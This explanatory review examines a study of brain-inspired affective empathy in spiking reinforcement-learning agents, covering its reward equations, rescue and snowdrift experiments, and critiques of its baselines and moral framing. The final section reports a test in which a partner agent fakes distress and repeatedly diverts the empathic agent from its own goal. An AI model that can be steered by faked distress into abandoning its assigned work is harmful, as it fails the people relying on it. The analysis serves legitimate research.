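# Brain-inspired affective empathy and altruism in reinforcement learning agents: the study by Zhao, Zeng and colleagues

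## What is the study, and what idea does it test?

*Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a small computer simulation in which one agent interrupts its own task to help another. In this rescue task, the study's main experiment, agent A moves across a grid towards a goal square while agent B wanders through a part of the grid that contains dangers. In the episode the researchers use to illustrate their result, agent A is very close to its goal when agent B gets into trouble and changes colour from green to red. Agent A turns back, walks to a square that restores agent B to green, and then sets off again for its goal, taking extra steps to get there. When the researchers suppressed the model's empathy component, agent A walked straight to its goal, although the rescue square was closer.

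Agent A learned the detour through reinforcement learning, a way of training a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. A learning rule then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely the next time the agent meets the same state. Over many rounds, or episodes, the agent settles into a consistent way of acting. The programmers choose what earns reward, and the agent learns its route from that. Agent A's task reward is ten points for reaching its goal, minus one point for each step, so an agent that learns from task reward alone will take the shortest path and will not step aside for others.

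This kind of reward is extrinsic, meaning that the designers attach points to events in the agent's surroundings. Intrinsic reward depends on a signal that arises inside the agent. Psychologists similarly distinguish between a child who reads for pocket money and one who reads out of curiosity. In the model, the intrinsic reward is the empathic reward, which rises when the distress that agent A shares with agent B subsides. Agent A learns from the sum of the task reward and the empathic reward. "Distress" here refers to a state of the program in which a certain group of simulated neurons fires, and the argument doesn't depend on anything more. The empathic reward is called intrinsic even though the researchers built the circuit that produces the signal and decided how much weight to give it.

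### Shared feeling as a reason to help

Empathy includes at least two abilities. Affective empathy is the sharing of another's emotion, such as feeling their distress as one's own. Cognitive empathy, also called theory of mind, is the ability to infer what another feels, believes or wants, without necessarily sharing the feeling. A father who winces as a needle goes into his daughter's arm shows affective empathy. A nurse who infers from the girl's clenched fist that she is frightened shows cognitive empathy, even if the nurse feels no fear. Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, regard affective empathy as more basic because it appears early in life and exists in rodents and birds.

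Zhao and colleagues base their hypothesis on the argument that the usual ways of making AI behave well, which impose principles and rules from outside, cannot give a system long-term stability or the ability to generalise to situations its designers did not foresee. For example, a delivery robot's rule against blocking corridors doesn't cover what to do when a person has fallen in one. If the robot registered the person's distress as a bad state of its own, it would benefit from ending that distress, even without a rule for falls.

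In the researchers' account of the human brain, seeing someone in distress activates the observer's own emotional circuits. This lowers dopamine, a brain chemical that carries information about reward. Helping relieves the other person's distress, so the observer's shared distress fades, dopamine rises, and the observer learns to help again.

The step from sharing a feeling to helping needs the most support in this account. At a National Academies workshop, the neuroscientist Claus Lamm described empathy as feeling someone else's emotional state while keeping a clear distinction between oneself and the other, and said that it does not automatically motivate people to help. The father in the clinic could ease his discomfort by looking out of the window. In the rescue task, agent A cannot ease its distress by looking away, because that distress ends only when agent B's does. The experiments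 therefore test whether shared distress can produce helping when helping is the only way to relieve it. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues largely assume that rules generalise poorly, though one experiment does compare the model with other ways of building social concern into a reward.

Eight researchers wrote the study: Feifei Zhao, Hui Feng, Haibo Tong, Zhengqiang Han, Erliang Lin, Enmeng Lu, Yinqian Sun and Yi Zeng. The group works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose Institute of Automation in Beijing helped fund the research. The group's website, BrainCog, lists Zhao as an associate professor with an interest in decision-making by spiking neural networks, whose units communicate by timed pulses, as biological neurons do. In *BrainCog* (2022), Zeng and 18 co-authors presented the group's open-source platform for building such networks.

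Zeng works in AI policy as well as research, which helps explain why a paper about simulated neurons opens with human values. The biographical page *Professor Yi Zeng* lists Zeng as a professor at the Institute of Automation, founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and director of the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. Zeng also sits on the United Nations' advisory body on AI.

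### The 2022 model

Hui Feng, Yi Zeng and Enmeng Lu had built the forerunner of the model two years earlier, in reaction against affective computing, the field that teaches machines to recognise and imitate emotional expressions. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026), a review chapter on empathy in robots, describes computational empathy as the simulation of empathic responses by systems that recognise and respond to emotional states. A program that sorts faces into happy and sad and picks a suitable reply would meet that description. Feng, Zeng and Lu would consider it well short of empathy, because it handles only the outward signs of emotion and has no state of its own that could match the other's.

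They therefore began by modeling pain in their agent. They drew on the free energy principle, a theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and works to keep its errors small. Before each step, the agent predicts where its command will move it. A collision with a dangerous object damages its controls, so a command to go right may send it left and the prediction fails. The model measures this error by adding up the squared differences between the predicted and actual coordinates of the pentagonal agent's corners. A sum of zero means a normal state, and anything above zero means pain. Nonzero sums can range from 3,125 to 12,500, but the researchers set them all to 3,125, so pain is either on or off. In the run they plot, the agent collides at step 19 and stays in pain until it reaches a safe zone at step 82.

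Next the agent had to connect its own pain with the look of pain in others. An agent in pain turns red, the model's equivalent of a grimace or a cry. Twenty "emotion" neurons represent pain, and when they fire they activate "motor" neurons, which produce the colour change. About 200 milliseconds later, the agent's "perception" neurons register the red. The motor neurons are still firing, so a learning rule that responds to the timing of pulses strengthens the connection from the perception neurons to the motor neurons. After 100 rounds, the sight of red on another agent is enough to activate the motor neurons and, through them, the pain neurons. Neuroscientists use the term mirror neurons for cells that respond both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. The simulated network developed cells with this property through training, but the researchers fixed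 the links between emotion and motor neurons in advance, reasoning that heredity determines how animals express emotion.

An agent that could not tell its own pain from another's would be a poor rescuer, because it might try to treat itself. Some of the motor neurons therefore receive inhibitory connections from perception, so that they fire when the agent is itself in pain but not when it only sees red elsewhere. When agent A sees a red agent B, its pain neurons fire but it stays green, and the firing pattern differs from the one produced by its own pain. This gives the model a rudimentary version of the distinction between self and other that Lamm's definition requires. Feng, Zeng and Lu acknowledge that they simplified the gating mechanism behind this distinction, and they call their model of pain "just a prototype".

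The researchers modelled their test on a 2011 experiment in which rats learned, by trial and error, to free companions from a container. A wall divides the grid into a danger zone and a safe zone. Agent B explores the danger zone and eventually hits the dangerous object. It cannot save itself, because the switch that opens a passage is on agent A's side. Agent A first touches the switch by accident. Agent B then escapes and turns green, which ends the pain agent A shares with it, and this relief serves as a reward. Agent A records the reward in a table that scores each action in each position, and uses the table to learn the quickest way to the switch. The researchers call the reward intrinsic because no human assigned points to the switch in advance.

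The 2022 study by Feng, Zeng and Lu demonstrates a mechanism. It shows the neurons firing as intended, the connections growing and the rescue taking place, but it does not include a comparison agent without the mirror network. Agent A also has no goal of its own to give up when it goes to the switch, so the experiment cannot show how it would weigh another's distress against its own interests. Altruism ordinarily involves some sacrifice by the helper, which this task does not require.

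The 2024 study gave agent A a competing goal. The agent now has a goal square as well as a rescue square, the two may lie in opposite directions, and it loses a point for every step. Zhao and colleagues also routed the shared emotion through simulated dopamine neurons to produce the empathic reward, and replaced the table of scores with a spiking network that learns which action to take. They also made the agent's empathy level, which is the firing rate of its negative-emotion neurons, adjustable from 0 to 100% by inhibiting a larger or smaller share of those neurons. With a competing goal and an adjustable empathy level, they could test how much shared distress it takes before the agent accepts a loss.

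The group was also working on cognitive empathy at the time. *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others* (2022) presents a spiking network with a theory of mind. Its agent detects when another agent's false beliefs about its surroundings would lead that agent into danger, and steps in to help. This agent also performs rescues in a grid world, with random starting positions and walls. Rescue behaviour alone therefore does not show affective empathy, since an agent can also rescue others by working out what they do not know.

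### The versions of 2024 and 2025

The study has two versions. The first, dated 29 October 2024, has "Affective Empathy" in its title, and the second, dated 6 November 2025, has "Emotional Empathy", which means the same thing. *IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing* has accepted the second version. The journal covers affective computing, a field whose usual methods were criticised in the 2022 paper.

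The 2024 abstract reported only the rescue task, and the 2025 abstract adds two settings. The first is a snowdrift game with three agents, in which clearing a drift benefits everyone but only the agent that clears it has to do the work. The researchers use it to test whether the model works in a larger group and how an agent's behaviour depends on its partners' empathy. The second is a demonstration with two small humanoid robots, in which one calls out "Stop it!" when a person bends the other's arm. The later version also includes tests in which agents see only part of the grid, and a test in which agent B fakes distress. The faking test exposes a weakness of affective empathy, because an agent that responds to the colour red will respond to any agent that can turn red. To counter this, the researchers let agent A check agent B's surroundings for an actual danger, which is a form of the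 cognitive empathy that the group had modelled separately in 2022.

The moral theory also changed. In 2024 the researchers derived their reward function from "moral utilitarianism". Utilitarians judge an action by the total welfare it produces, so agent A might rightly leave agent B in trouble if A's own goal mattered more. In the 2025 version, the researchers appeal to deontology, the family of moral theories based on duties, and give the agent the duty of "Never remaining indifferent to others in distress." They compare this with the ranked priorities of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, fictional rules that require a robot to put human safety before obedience and obedience before its own survival.

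A duty of this kind is in tension with an argument against rules. To reconcile the two, the researchers give the empathic reward extra weight in the total reward and let the agent learn the corresponding behaviour, rather than writing the duty into its instructions. However, because the total combines two rewards, one can still outweigh the other.

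## How does another agent's distress become a reward?

The model consists of two networks of simulated neurons, linked by a simulated dopamine signal. One network reproduces agent B's distress inside agent A, and the other chooses agent A's moves. In the 2025 version, the whole model has about 16,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is tiny by current standards. Choosing one move takes about 70 million arithmetic operations.

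### Learning to share distress

As in the 2022 model, agent A first explores the grid and learns to connect its own distress with the colour red. Zhao and colleagues set the emotion neurons to fire first, the mirror neurons after 100 milliseconds, and the perception neurons after 200.

Each neuron is of a standard type, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It accumulates incoming current as voltage, loses some of that voltage over time, and emits a pulse when the voltage reaches a threshold. It then resets. Feng, Zeng and Lu gave the equation in 2022:

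τ × du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R × I

Here u is the voltage, u_rest its resting value, I the incoming current, R the resistance, and τ a constant that sets how quickly the voltage leaks away.

Connections between neurons grow through spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a learning rule in which the change depends on the gap between two neurons' pulses:

change in connection = 0.5 × exp(−gap / 20 ms)

A gap of 5 milliseconds strengthens the connection by about 0.39, and a gap of 100 milliseconds by about 0.003. If each neuron fired once, the built-in delays would therefore prevent almost all learning. The 2022 model avoided this because its neurons kept firing long enough to overlap. It learned only the connections from perception to motor neurons, whereas the newer model strengthens connections among all three groups.

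After this training, the same emotion neurons fire when agent A sees a red agent B as when agent A is in distress itself, so agent A doesn't need a second network to estimate what agent B feels.

### From shared distress to dopamine

The emotion neurons inhibit the dopamine neurons, so the dopamine neurons fire less when agent A shares agent B's distress. Three equations turn their firing rate into the empathic reward, written here as DA:

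DA(t) = 30 × δ(t)

δ(t) = S(t) − P(t)

P(t+1) = P(t) + 0.2 × δ(t)

S(t) is the firing rate of the dopamine neurons at step t, and P(t) is the rate the model predicts. The difference between them, δ(t), is the prediction error. P starts at zero and moves a fifth of the way towards the latest value of S at every step, so it is a running average of recent firing. If S stays constant, P approaches it and the reward fades to zero. The agent therefore gets no lasting reward for calm, and the penalty for continuing distress also fades.

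This worked example uses the paper's equations but is not from the paper. Suppose that the dopamine neurons fire at a rate of 0.5 when agent A is calm and 0 when it shares agent B's distress, and that P has settled at 0.5. Agent B turns red at step 1, and agent A reaches the rescue square at step 4.

| Step | Event | S | P | δ | DA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent B turns red | 0 | 0.500 | −0.500 | −15.0 |
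| 2 | Distress continues | 0 | 0.400 | −0.400 | −12.0 |
| 3 | Distress continues | 0 | 0.320 | −0.320 | −9.6 |
| 4 | Rescue | 0.5 | 0.256 | 0.244 | 7.3 |
| 5 | Calm | 0.5 | 0.305 | 0.195 | 5.9 |
| 6 | Calm | 0.5 | 0.344 | 0.156 | 4.7 |

Relief produces a reward because P has fallen during the distress, so ordinary dopamine firing now exceeds the prediction.

The researchers set the empathy level by giving a chosen share of the emotion neurons one inhibitory connection each, all of the same fixed strength. The idea comes from Homberg and colleagues' hypothesis that highly sensitive people have weaker inhibition of the brain's emotional regions. When inhibition silences more of the emotion neurons, agent B's distress lowers dopamine less, and relief raises it less. If the drop in the example were 0.25 instead of 0.5, every number in the last column would halve.

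### How the reward changes the agent's moves

The network that chooses agent A's moves receives the agent's two coordinates and a distress flag, which is −1 when the negative-emotion neurons are firing and 0 otherwise. The flag lets the agent learn different moves for the same square, such as heading for its goal when agent B is safe and for the rescue square when agent B is in trouble. Because the flag does not show how strong the distress is, moderate and high empathy differ for this network mainly in the size of the reward.

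Each possible move has a group of 50 action neurons, and the agent makes the move whose group fires most. The task reward and the empathic reward then combine to train the network:

total reward = task reward + DA

The training rule has to connect a reward with the neural activity that led to it, even though the reward comes later. It does this with an eligibility trace, which *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* describes as a temporary memory, stored at a connection, of recent joint firing by the two neurons it links. Zhao and colleagues write the rule as follows, where e is the trace:

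change in e = −e / 10 ms + timing-based change

change in connection = total reward × change in e

A positive total reward strengthens connections that have just contributed to a move, and a negative one weakens them. With the constant of 10 milliseconds, a trace loses almost two-thirds of its strength in that time and more than 99 per cent in 50 milliseconds. This is much faster than in experiments cited in *Training a spiking neuronal network model of visual-motor cortex*, which found traces of one to five seconds in several brain regions. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2007 paper by Eugene Izhikevich for their rule, and *Example* (Dumas, 2018), a program adapted from that paper, used a constant of 1,000 milliseconds. If one move on the grid takes much longer than 10 milliseconds of simulated time, a reward will affect little except the move immediately before it.

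### What does the agent sacrifice?

Zhao and colleagues define altruistic preference as the empathic reward's share of the total reward, DA / (DA + task reward), and report that agent A starts to help when this share exceeds 0.473. With a task reward of ten points, the empathic reward at that threshold is 10 × 0.473 / 0.527, or about nine points. Each step subtracts one point, so this reward offsets about nine extra steps.

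In the paper's example without empathy, agent A is four squares from its goal and two from the rescue square. Going straight to the goal earns 10 − 4 = 6 points. On an open grid, the detour takes at most eight steps, two to the rescue square and six from there to the goal. With eight steps, the task reward is 10 − 8 = 2 points, and if relief adds nine points, the total is 11. The agent then gives up four points of task reward but gains five points in total reward, so the detour is a sacrifice only in task reward. Whether relieving one's own distress can count as altruism is a separate question.

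An agent that maximised this total would accept a four-step detour for any relief worth more than four points. The reported threshold is more than twice that, perhaps because it is an average over many random layouts or because of how the learning rule works.

This calculation counts the relief and leaves out the distress that came before it. Rearranging the third equation gives δ(t) = [P(t+1) − P(t)] / 0.2. When these errors are added up over an episode, every intermediate value of P cancels:

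sum of δ = [P(end) − P(start)] / 0.2

The empathic reward over the episode is 30 times this sum, or 150 times the change in P. If P returns to its starting value, the total is zero, so a full cycle of distress and rescue gives the agent no net empathic reward. In the table, the three steps of distress subtract 36.6 points, and relief eventually adds back the same amount if agent A stays calm for long enough.

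Helping can still be the better choice, because ignoring agent B also reduces agent A's reward. By the end of step 6 in the example, agent A has rescued agent B and lost a total of 18.7 points of empathic reward. It would have lost 55.3 if it had ignored agent B for all six steps. Even so, rescuing agent B leaves agent A no better off than if agent B had never been in trouble.

The effect of these rewards on learning is harder to predict, because the learning rule adjusts connections after each move rather than adding up the rewards of a whole episode. The loss of 15 points at step 1 follows a move that agent A chose while its distress flag was still 0, and that move had nothing to do with agent B's accident. The gain of 7.3 at step 4 follows the move onto the rescue square, which agent A chose with the flag at −1. The rule can therefore strengthen the rescuing move without subtracting the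 earlier loss. However, the moves at steps 2 and 3 bring negative rewards, even if they brought agent A closer to the rescue square. The equations alone don't settle how the agent learns to approach the square, because that depends on how long traces last relative to moves and how much the agent explores.

The brief memory also makes a late rescue earn more than an early one at the moment of relief. With the same firing rates, a rescue after one step of distress earns three points and a rescue after ten steps earns 13.4, because P has had more time to fall. A rule that credits only the latest move would therefore reinforce the late rescue more strongly. The penalty for each step and the negative signal during distress discourage delay.

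### Does the reward express a moral theory?

In the 2025 version, Zhao and colleagues invoke a duty that depends on giving the empathic reward extra weight, but their formula for the total reward simply adds its parts, with no separate weight. The empathic part dominates only because the constant in the first equation is as large as 30. With a constant of 3, the relief that now earns nine points would earn 0.9, less than the agent loses by taking one extra step.

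A strict duty to help would not depend on such a comparison. A programmer could build one by having the agent first choose whatever best relieved distress and consider task reward only to break ties. That agent would cross the whole grid to help. If the two rewards are added together instead, a long enough detour can outweigh the relief. For example, if each step lost the agent five points, relief worth nine points would no longer justify a two-step detour. Agents with moderate empathy do help less often when the rescue square is farther away, as expected from a trade-off. Agents with the highest empathy levels help at almost any distance tested, but either a duty or a sufficiently large number in a sum could produce this behaviour.

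The utilitarian label of 2024 has a different problem. *From computational ethics to morality* (2023) connects moral theories to reward functions. Maximising overall happiness corresponds to utilitarianism, while a reward built only from quantities that belong to the individual corresponds to ethical egoism, the view that each person should pursue their own good. Both parts of agent A's reward, the points for its own goal and the change in its own dopamine, belong to agent A. If the researchers lower agent A's empathy level, agent B's distress counts for less in that reward, even though agent B is in just as much trouble. A utilitarian would give that distress the same weight as before.

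By this test the formula is egoist, but that word is misleading here too, because the researchers designed agent A so that its own reward depends on agent B's state. The formula is more accurately a weighted trade-off between two rewards, and the researchers set the moral priority by choosing the weights.

### The neuroscience behind the design

The model's mirror neurons are based on research on monkeys. Nautilus' *A Closer Look at the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024) traces the discovery to 1991, when Vittorio Gallese and Giacomo Rizzolatti were recording from monkeys' neurons at the University of Parma. Some of the cells that fired when a monkey picked up an object also fired when Gallese picked one up. This finding was about movement, so applying it to shared emotion requires further evidence.

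Some of the best evidence comes from rats. In *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019) recorded from a region of the frontal brain that also responds to pain in humans. They found 59 cells that responded when a rat watched another rat receive electric shocks. Of these, 28 also responded when a laser caused the watching rat pain, and only three of those 28 responded to a sound that the rat had learned to fear. When the researchers temporarily silenced the region in other rats, the animals froze less when they saw another rat shocked but just as much when they heard the feared sound.

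These results support two features of the model. Cells that respond to an animal's own pain can also respond to another's, and rats show strong signs of shared distress only if they have received shocks themselves. Agent A must also experience distress before it can recognise it. But the rats' mirror-like cells are in the emotional region, while the model places its mirror neurons between perception and emotion. Carrillo and colleagues also caution that differences in arousal, rather than pain and fear as such, might explain why the cells respond differently. And they measured freezing, which is a sign of distress but does not help the other rat.

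Zhao and colleagues drew on a mouse study by Song, Wei and colleagues, *An ACC-VTA-ACC positive-feedback loop mediates the persistence of neuropathic pain* (2024), for the link from emotion to dopamine. The study traced a circuit from the anterior cingulate cortex, the region that Carrillo and colleagues studied, to the ventral tegmental area, a source of dopamine. Activity in the cingulate cortex suppresses dopamine neurons there, as in the model. But the mice had injured nerves, so the study concerned their own lasting pain and did not test empathy.

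The model also simplifies the circuit. In the mice, the cingulate neurons excite intermediate neurons, which then inhibit the dopamine neurons, whereas the model's emotion neurons inhibit the dopamine neurons directly. The mouse dopamine neurons also send signals back to the cingulate cortex, which helps to keep pain going, but the model's equations leave out this feedback. The model's prediction error is also simpler than the brain's. *From computational ethics to morality* notes that dopamine neurons respond to cues that predict a reward, as well as to unexpected rewards. P is one running average that does not depend on where agent A is or what it sees, so it cannot reflect that approaching the rescue square will soon bring relief.

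The role of mirror neurons in human empathy is still in dispute. *The body in language, the language beyond the body* discusses a brain-imaging study in which people with stronger mirror activity while listening to actions scored higher on an empathy questionnaire, but differences in that activity explained only about 40 per cent of the variation in scores. Heyes and Catmur's review *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* concludes that mirror areas help with basic processing of observed actions, such as telling one grip from another, but not with working out what the other person intends. That finding mainly concerns cognitive empathy, which the basic model does not include. *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* reports continuing debate over whether people need the mirror system to share emotions at all, which is a more direct difficulty for the model.

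This dispute matters more for the claim that the model resembles a brain than for what the agent can learn. A programmer could produce much the same reward by connecting a detector for the colour red directly to the dopamine neurons. With the mirror network, agent A instead learns that connection from its own experience of distress.

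## What did the agents do, and what do the experiments show?

### The rescue task

Zhao and colleagues trained agent A for 2,000 episodes at different empathy levels and counted its rescues in each block of ten episodes. After training stabilized, agent A rescued agent B in every episode at 95% empathy. At 70% it made five to nine rescues per block, at 45% three to six, and at 10% none.

Agent A lost points by helping. Agents at 20% or below never helped, and lost an average of five points per episode for the steps they took. In a separate run of ten trials with an honest partner, an agent at 95% made ten rescues and lost an average of twelve points per trial. If the layouts were comparable, a rescue took about seven extra steps, fewer than the roughly nine that the empathic reward offsets at the reported threshold. Agent A also reached its own goal in all ten trials. Because helping only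 delayed that goal, the task cannot show what agent A would do if a rescue meant failing to reach it.

The researchers also varied how far agent A was from the rescue square when agent B got into trouble. At empathy levels between 80% and 100%, distance changed the number of rescues by at most about one. Between 30% and 75%, rescues fell sharply as the distance grew. Between 5% and 25%, agent A helped only a few times, when the rescue square was very close. Zhao and colleagues liken the behaviour at high empathy to moral intuition and the behaviour at moderate empathy to moral reasoning. However, the same network produces both, with no extra step of reasoning at moderate empathy. An agent at 45% empathy that helps when the square is near but not when it is far is responding to a smaller reward at the greater distance.

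The study's opening illustration compares an agent at 100% with one at 0%, but the agent at 10% makes a better comparison. At 0%, agent A's negative-emotion neurons do not fire, so it gets no empathic reward, but its distress flag also stays at 0, so it cannot detect that agent B is in trouble. At 10%, some of these neurons still fire, so agent A should receive the flag, yet it still does not help. This result supports the researchers' view that empathy has to pass a certain strength before it changes behaviour.

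It is less clear how well the learned behaviour carries over to new situations. Zhao and colleagues report that they randomised the positions of the agents, the danger, the goal and the rescue square. But the network that chooses agent A's moves receives only agent A's own coordinates and the distress flag. If the goal and the rescue square moved between episodes, agent A could not work out from that input where they were, and it could hardly reach both in about twelve steps. Most likely, the researchers either trained agent A afresh for each layout, or kept the two squares in place during training and varied only the starting positions and the timing of the accident. In either case, the experiment does not show one trained agent helping in a layout that is new to it. This matters because the researchers criticise rules for failing to generalise.

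### The comparison with people

Zhao and colleagues report that their model agrees with a finding about human altruism from *Computational and Neurobiological Substrates of Cost-Benefit Integration in Altruistic Helping Decision* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2021). In that study, students in Shanghai were asked to give up part of their pay to spare a stranger 30 seconds of unpleasant noise. Each participant first rated a series of noises, and the researchers used the ratings to choose ten levels that rose in equal steps of unpleasantness for that person. Participants then made 160 decisions in a brain scanner, with different noise levels paired with different sums of money. They helped more often when the noise was worse and less often when helping cost more.

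The researchers tested 15 formulas against the choices of the 33 people in the analysis. The best was

value = −k × N^a − (1 − k) × M

where N is the noise level the stranger would hear, M is the money the participant would give up, and a allows the harm to grow unevenly with the noise level. The weight k, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the participant cares about the stranger's comfort relative to their own money. After the scan, participants filled in a questionnaire about their empathy in general. People with higher empathy scores tended to have a higher k, with a correlation of 0.38, so the scores accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in k.

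The questionnaire and the weight were measured separately, so this finding could have failed. The corresponding correlation in Zhao and colleagues' study could not easily have failed, because they define altruistic preference as the empathic reward's share of the total reward. With a task reward of 10 points, an empathic reward of 5 gives a preference of 0.33, and an empathic reward of 20 gives 0.67. The share must rise whenever the empathic reward rises, and the researchers control the empathic reward through the empathy level. The formula does not include any of agent A's choices. The positive correlation confirms that the circuit passes the setting through to the reward as designed, but it is not independent evidence that the model behaves like a person.

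For a fairer counterpart to k, the researchers could use agent A's choices to estimate how many extra steps it will take for a rescue at each empathy level, much as Hu and colleagues estimated how much money people would give up. The results on distance come close to this and show the same trend as the human data, since agents with more empathy accept longer detours. The agreement is loose, though, because the 33 people differed in much besides empathy, while the agents are one network with an adjustable setting. Zhao and colleagues also match their empathy level to the questionnaire score because, they argue, the score predicts how strongly emotional regions of the brain respond. In Hu and colleagues' data, however, the link between the score and activity in the insula, a region involved in empathy, fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068).

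It is also hard to tell which human pattern the model matches. In *Prosocial decisions in naturalistic helping scenarios are predicted by cost-benefit tradeoffs*, people with more empathy were more willing to help regardless of the balance of costs and benefits. Hu and colleagues found instead that empathic people put more weight on the other person's benefit. Telling these patterns apart requires varying how much the other person needs help. Agent B's distress is either on or off, so in the rescue task, putting more weight on relieving that distress would look the same as a general willingness to help.

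### The snowdrift game

The snowdrift game places three agents on an eight-by-eight grid with ten snowdrifts. When one agent clears a drift, all three receive 6 points and the agent that cleared it loses 4. Versions of this game with the same payoffs are common tests of cooperation, and appear in *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024).

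An agent that clears a drift still gains 2 points from it. If one agent cleared all ten alone, it would earn 20 points while the other two earned 60 each. If nobody cleared any, all three would earn nothing. A selfish agent should wait if it expects others to do the work, and clear if it doesn't. Altruism here means accepting a smaller gain than the others, whereas agent A in the rescue task gives up points outright.

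After 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, groups of highly empathic agents cleared about 8.5 drifts per episode. Zhao and colleagues compared this with four other methods:

| Method | Drifts cleared | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking model with high empathy | 8.5 | 1.40 |
| Prosocial agents | 6.71 | 2.27 |
| Inequity aversion | 6.2 | 2.02 |
| Empathic DQN | 4.59 | 1.50 |
| DQN | 4.28 | not given |

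DQN, or deep Q-network, is a standard learner that uses a neural network to estimate how much future reward each action will bring, and it considers only its own reward. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) introduced empathic DQN, which also estimates how good another agent's position would be for itself and includes that estimate when it values an action. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) adapted inequity aversion from behavioural economics. Agents with inequity aversion lose points when they earn either less or more than others. Prosocial agents, from *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017), count their partners' rewards as part of their own.

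The ranking is not good evidence for empathy, because the methods differ in how they learn as well as in how they treat other agents. When Zhao and colleagues set their spiking network's empathy level to zero, its agents cleared about 0.3 drifts, while DQN agents, which also have no concern for others, cleared 4.28. The spiking network needed an empathy level of about 50% to roughly match DQN, clearing 4.6. One possible reason is that its learning rule strengthens whatever an agent has just done when a reward arrives. An agent standing idle when another clears a drift receives 6 points for standing idle, while the other agent receives a net 2 for clearing.

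The comparison within the spiking model is cleaner, because changing only the empathy level raises the number of drifts the group clears from 0.3 to about 8.5. The effect is large, but it may not come from empathy alone. The researchers start every agent in a negative emotional state because there is so much snow, and the neurons they inhibit to lower empathy also represent an agent's own distress. An agent at 100% empathy may therefore clear snow partly to end its own discomfort. To separate the two motives, the researchers would have to leave each agent's own distress intact and block only its response to the others.

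The baselines also have problems. A prosocial agent that values the average reward gains 14/3 points (about 4.7) from every cleared drift, whoever clears it. It has no reason to leave any snow, so the 3.3 drifts that these agents left on average suggest a failure of learning rather than a lack of concern. Hughes and colleagues describe a known version of this problem, the lazy agent problem, in which training agents on the group's reward works poorly. Peysakhovich and Lerer also designed their method for a different kind of game, the stag hunt, where cooperation earns the most reward but only if the partner also cooperates. They warned that more concern for others could be counterproductive in games without that structure.

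Inequity aversion depends heavily on two weights, one for earning less than others and one for earning more. Hughes and colleagues tried a range of values and got their strongest results with 5 and 0.05. Applied to a single clearing in the snowdrift game, and without the smoothing over time that they used, those weights would give the clearer

2 − (5/2) × (4 + 4) = −18 points

because both of the others have earned 4 points more. Such an agent would avoid clearing altogether. In Hughes and colleagues' own games, agents could fine one another, so an agent that resented earning less could punish the idle. Zhao and colleagues describe no fines in theirs. Their inequity-averse agents cleared 6.2 drifts, which suggests that they chose gentler weights, but they do not report which weights they used or whether they tried others.

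Bussmann and colleagues built empathic DQN to stop a robot from harming a cat or hoarding batteries, and their algorithm considers only one other agent at a time. It gains little from imagining itself in another agent's place in a game where clearing a drift gives everyone the same 6 points wherever they stand. Its low score is therefore better evidence of a poor fit with this game than of a flaw in cognitive empathy.

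### Partners and restricted views

In another test, the researchers gave two agents different empathy levels and counted how many drifts one of them cleared. Agents at 100% cleared snow whatever their partner did, and agents at 0% almost never cleared any. An agent at 75% cleared less when its partner was at 100%. With a partner at 50%, it tended to wait until the partner had cleared a drift and shown distress from doing so, and then cleared one itself. With a partner at 0% or 25%, it cleared almost as many drifts as an agent at 100%. The least helpful partners therefore got the most help, which would make highly empathic agents easy to exploit.

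Zhao and colleagues suggest that fair turn-taking might develop in the game. The totals do not show whether it did, because a group can clear 8.5 drifts whether its agents share the work or one agent does nearly all of it.

The researchers also limited how much of the grid each agent could see:

| Empathy level | Full view | 5 × 5 squares | 3 × 3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.53 | 8.22 | 6.79 |
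| 75% | 8.42 | 7.89 | 5.99 |
| 50% | 4.60 | 6.00 | 4.91 |
| 25% | 1.27 | 2.12 | 0.95 |
| 0% | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

The researchers' text swaps the first two full-view figures, but they differ little either way, and raising empathy beyond 75% adds little. With the smallest view, highly empathic agents cleared less snow, which makes sense if they often could not see anyone to empathise with. But at 50% empathy, agents did better with either restricted view than with a full one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent that sees less of its partners relies on them less and does more of the work itself. This fits their observation that low-empathy agents sometimes all stood near a drift, each waiting for another to clear it.

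### A partner that fakes distress

The deception test reused the rescue task with two changes to agent B. It turned red half the time when it was in no danger, and after each rescue it kept wandering and could get into trouble again. Agent A, at 95% empathy, played ten trials of up to 100 steps.

| Condition | Real rescues | Deceived rescues | Own goal reached | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
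| Honest partner | 10 | 0 | 10 of 10 | 12 |
| Deceptive partner | 124 | 63 | 4 of 10 | 60.9 |
| Deceptive partner, with a check | 12 | 0 | 10 of 10 | 10.8 |

About a third of agent A's rescues were responses to false alarms. If the cost again counts steps, agent A made 187 rescues in roughly 609 steps, or about one every three steps, so it must have spent much of its time on or near the rescue square. In six trials it never reached its own goal. A real person could keep such an agent from its work by showing it a steady supply of apparent distress, without harming it or taking control of it.

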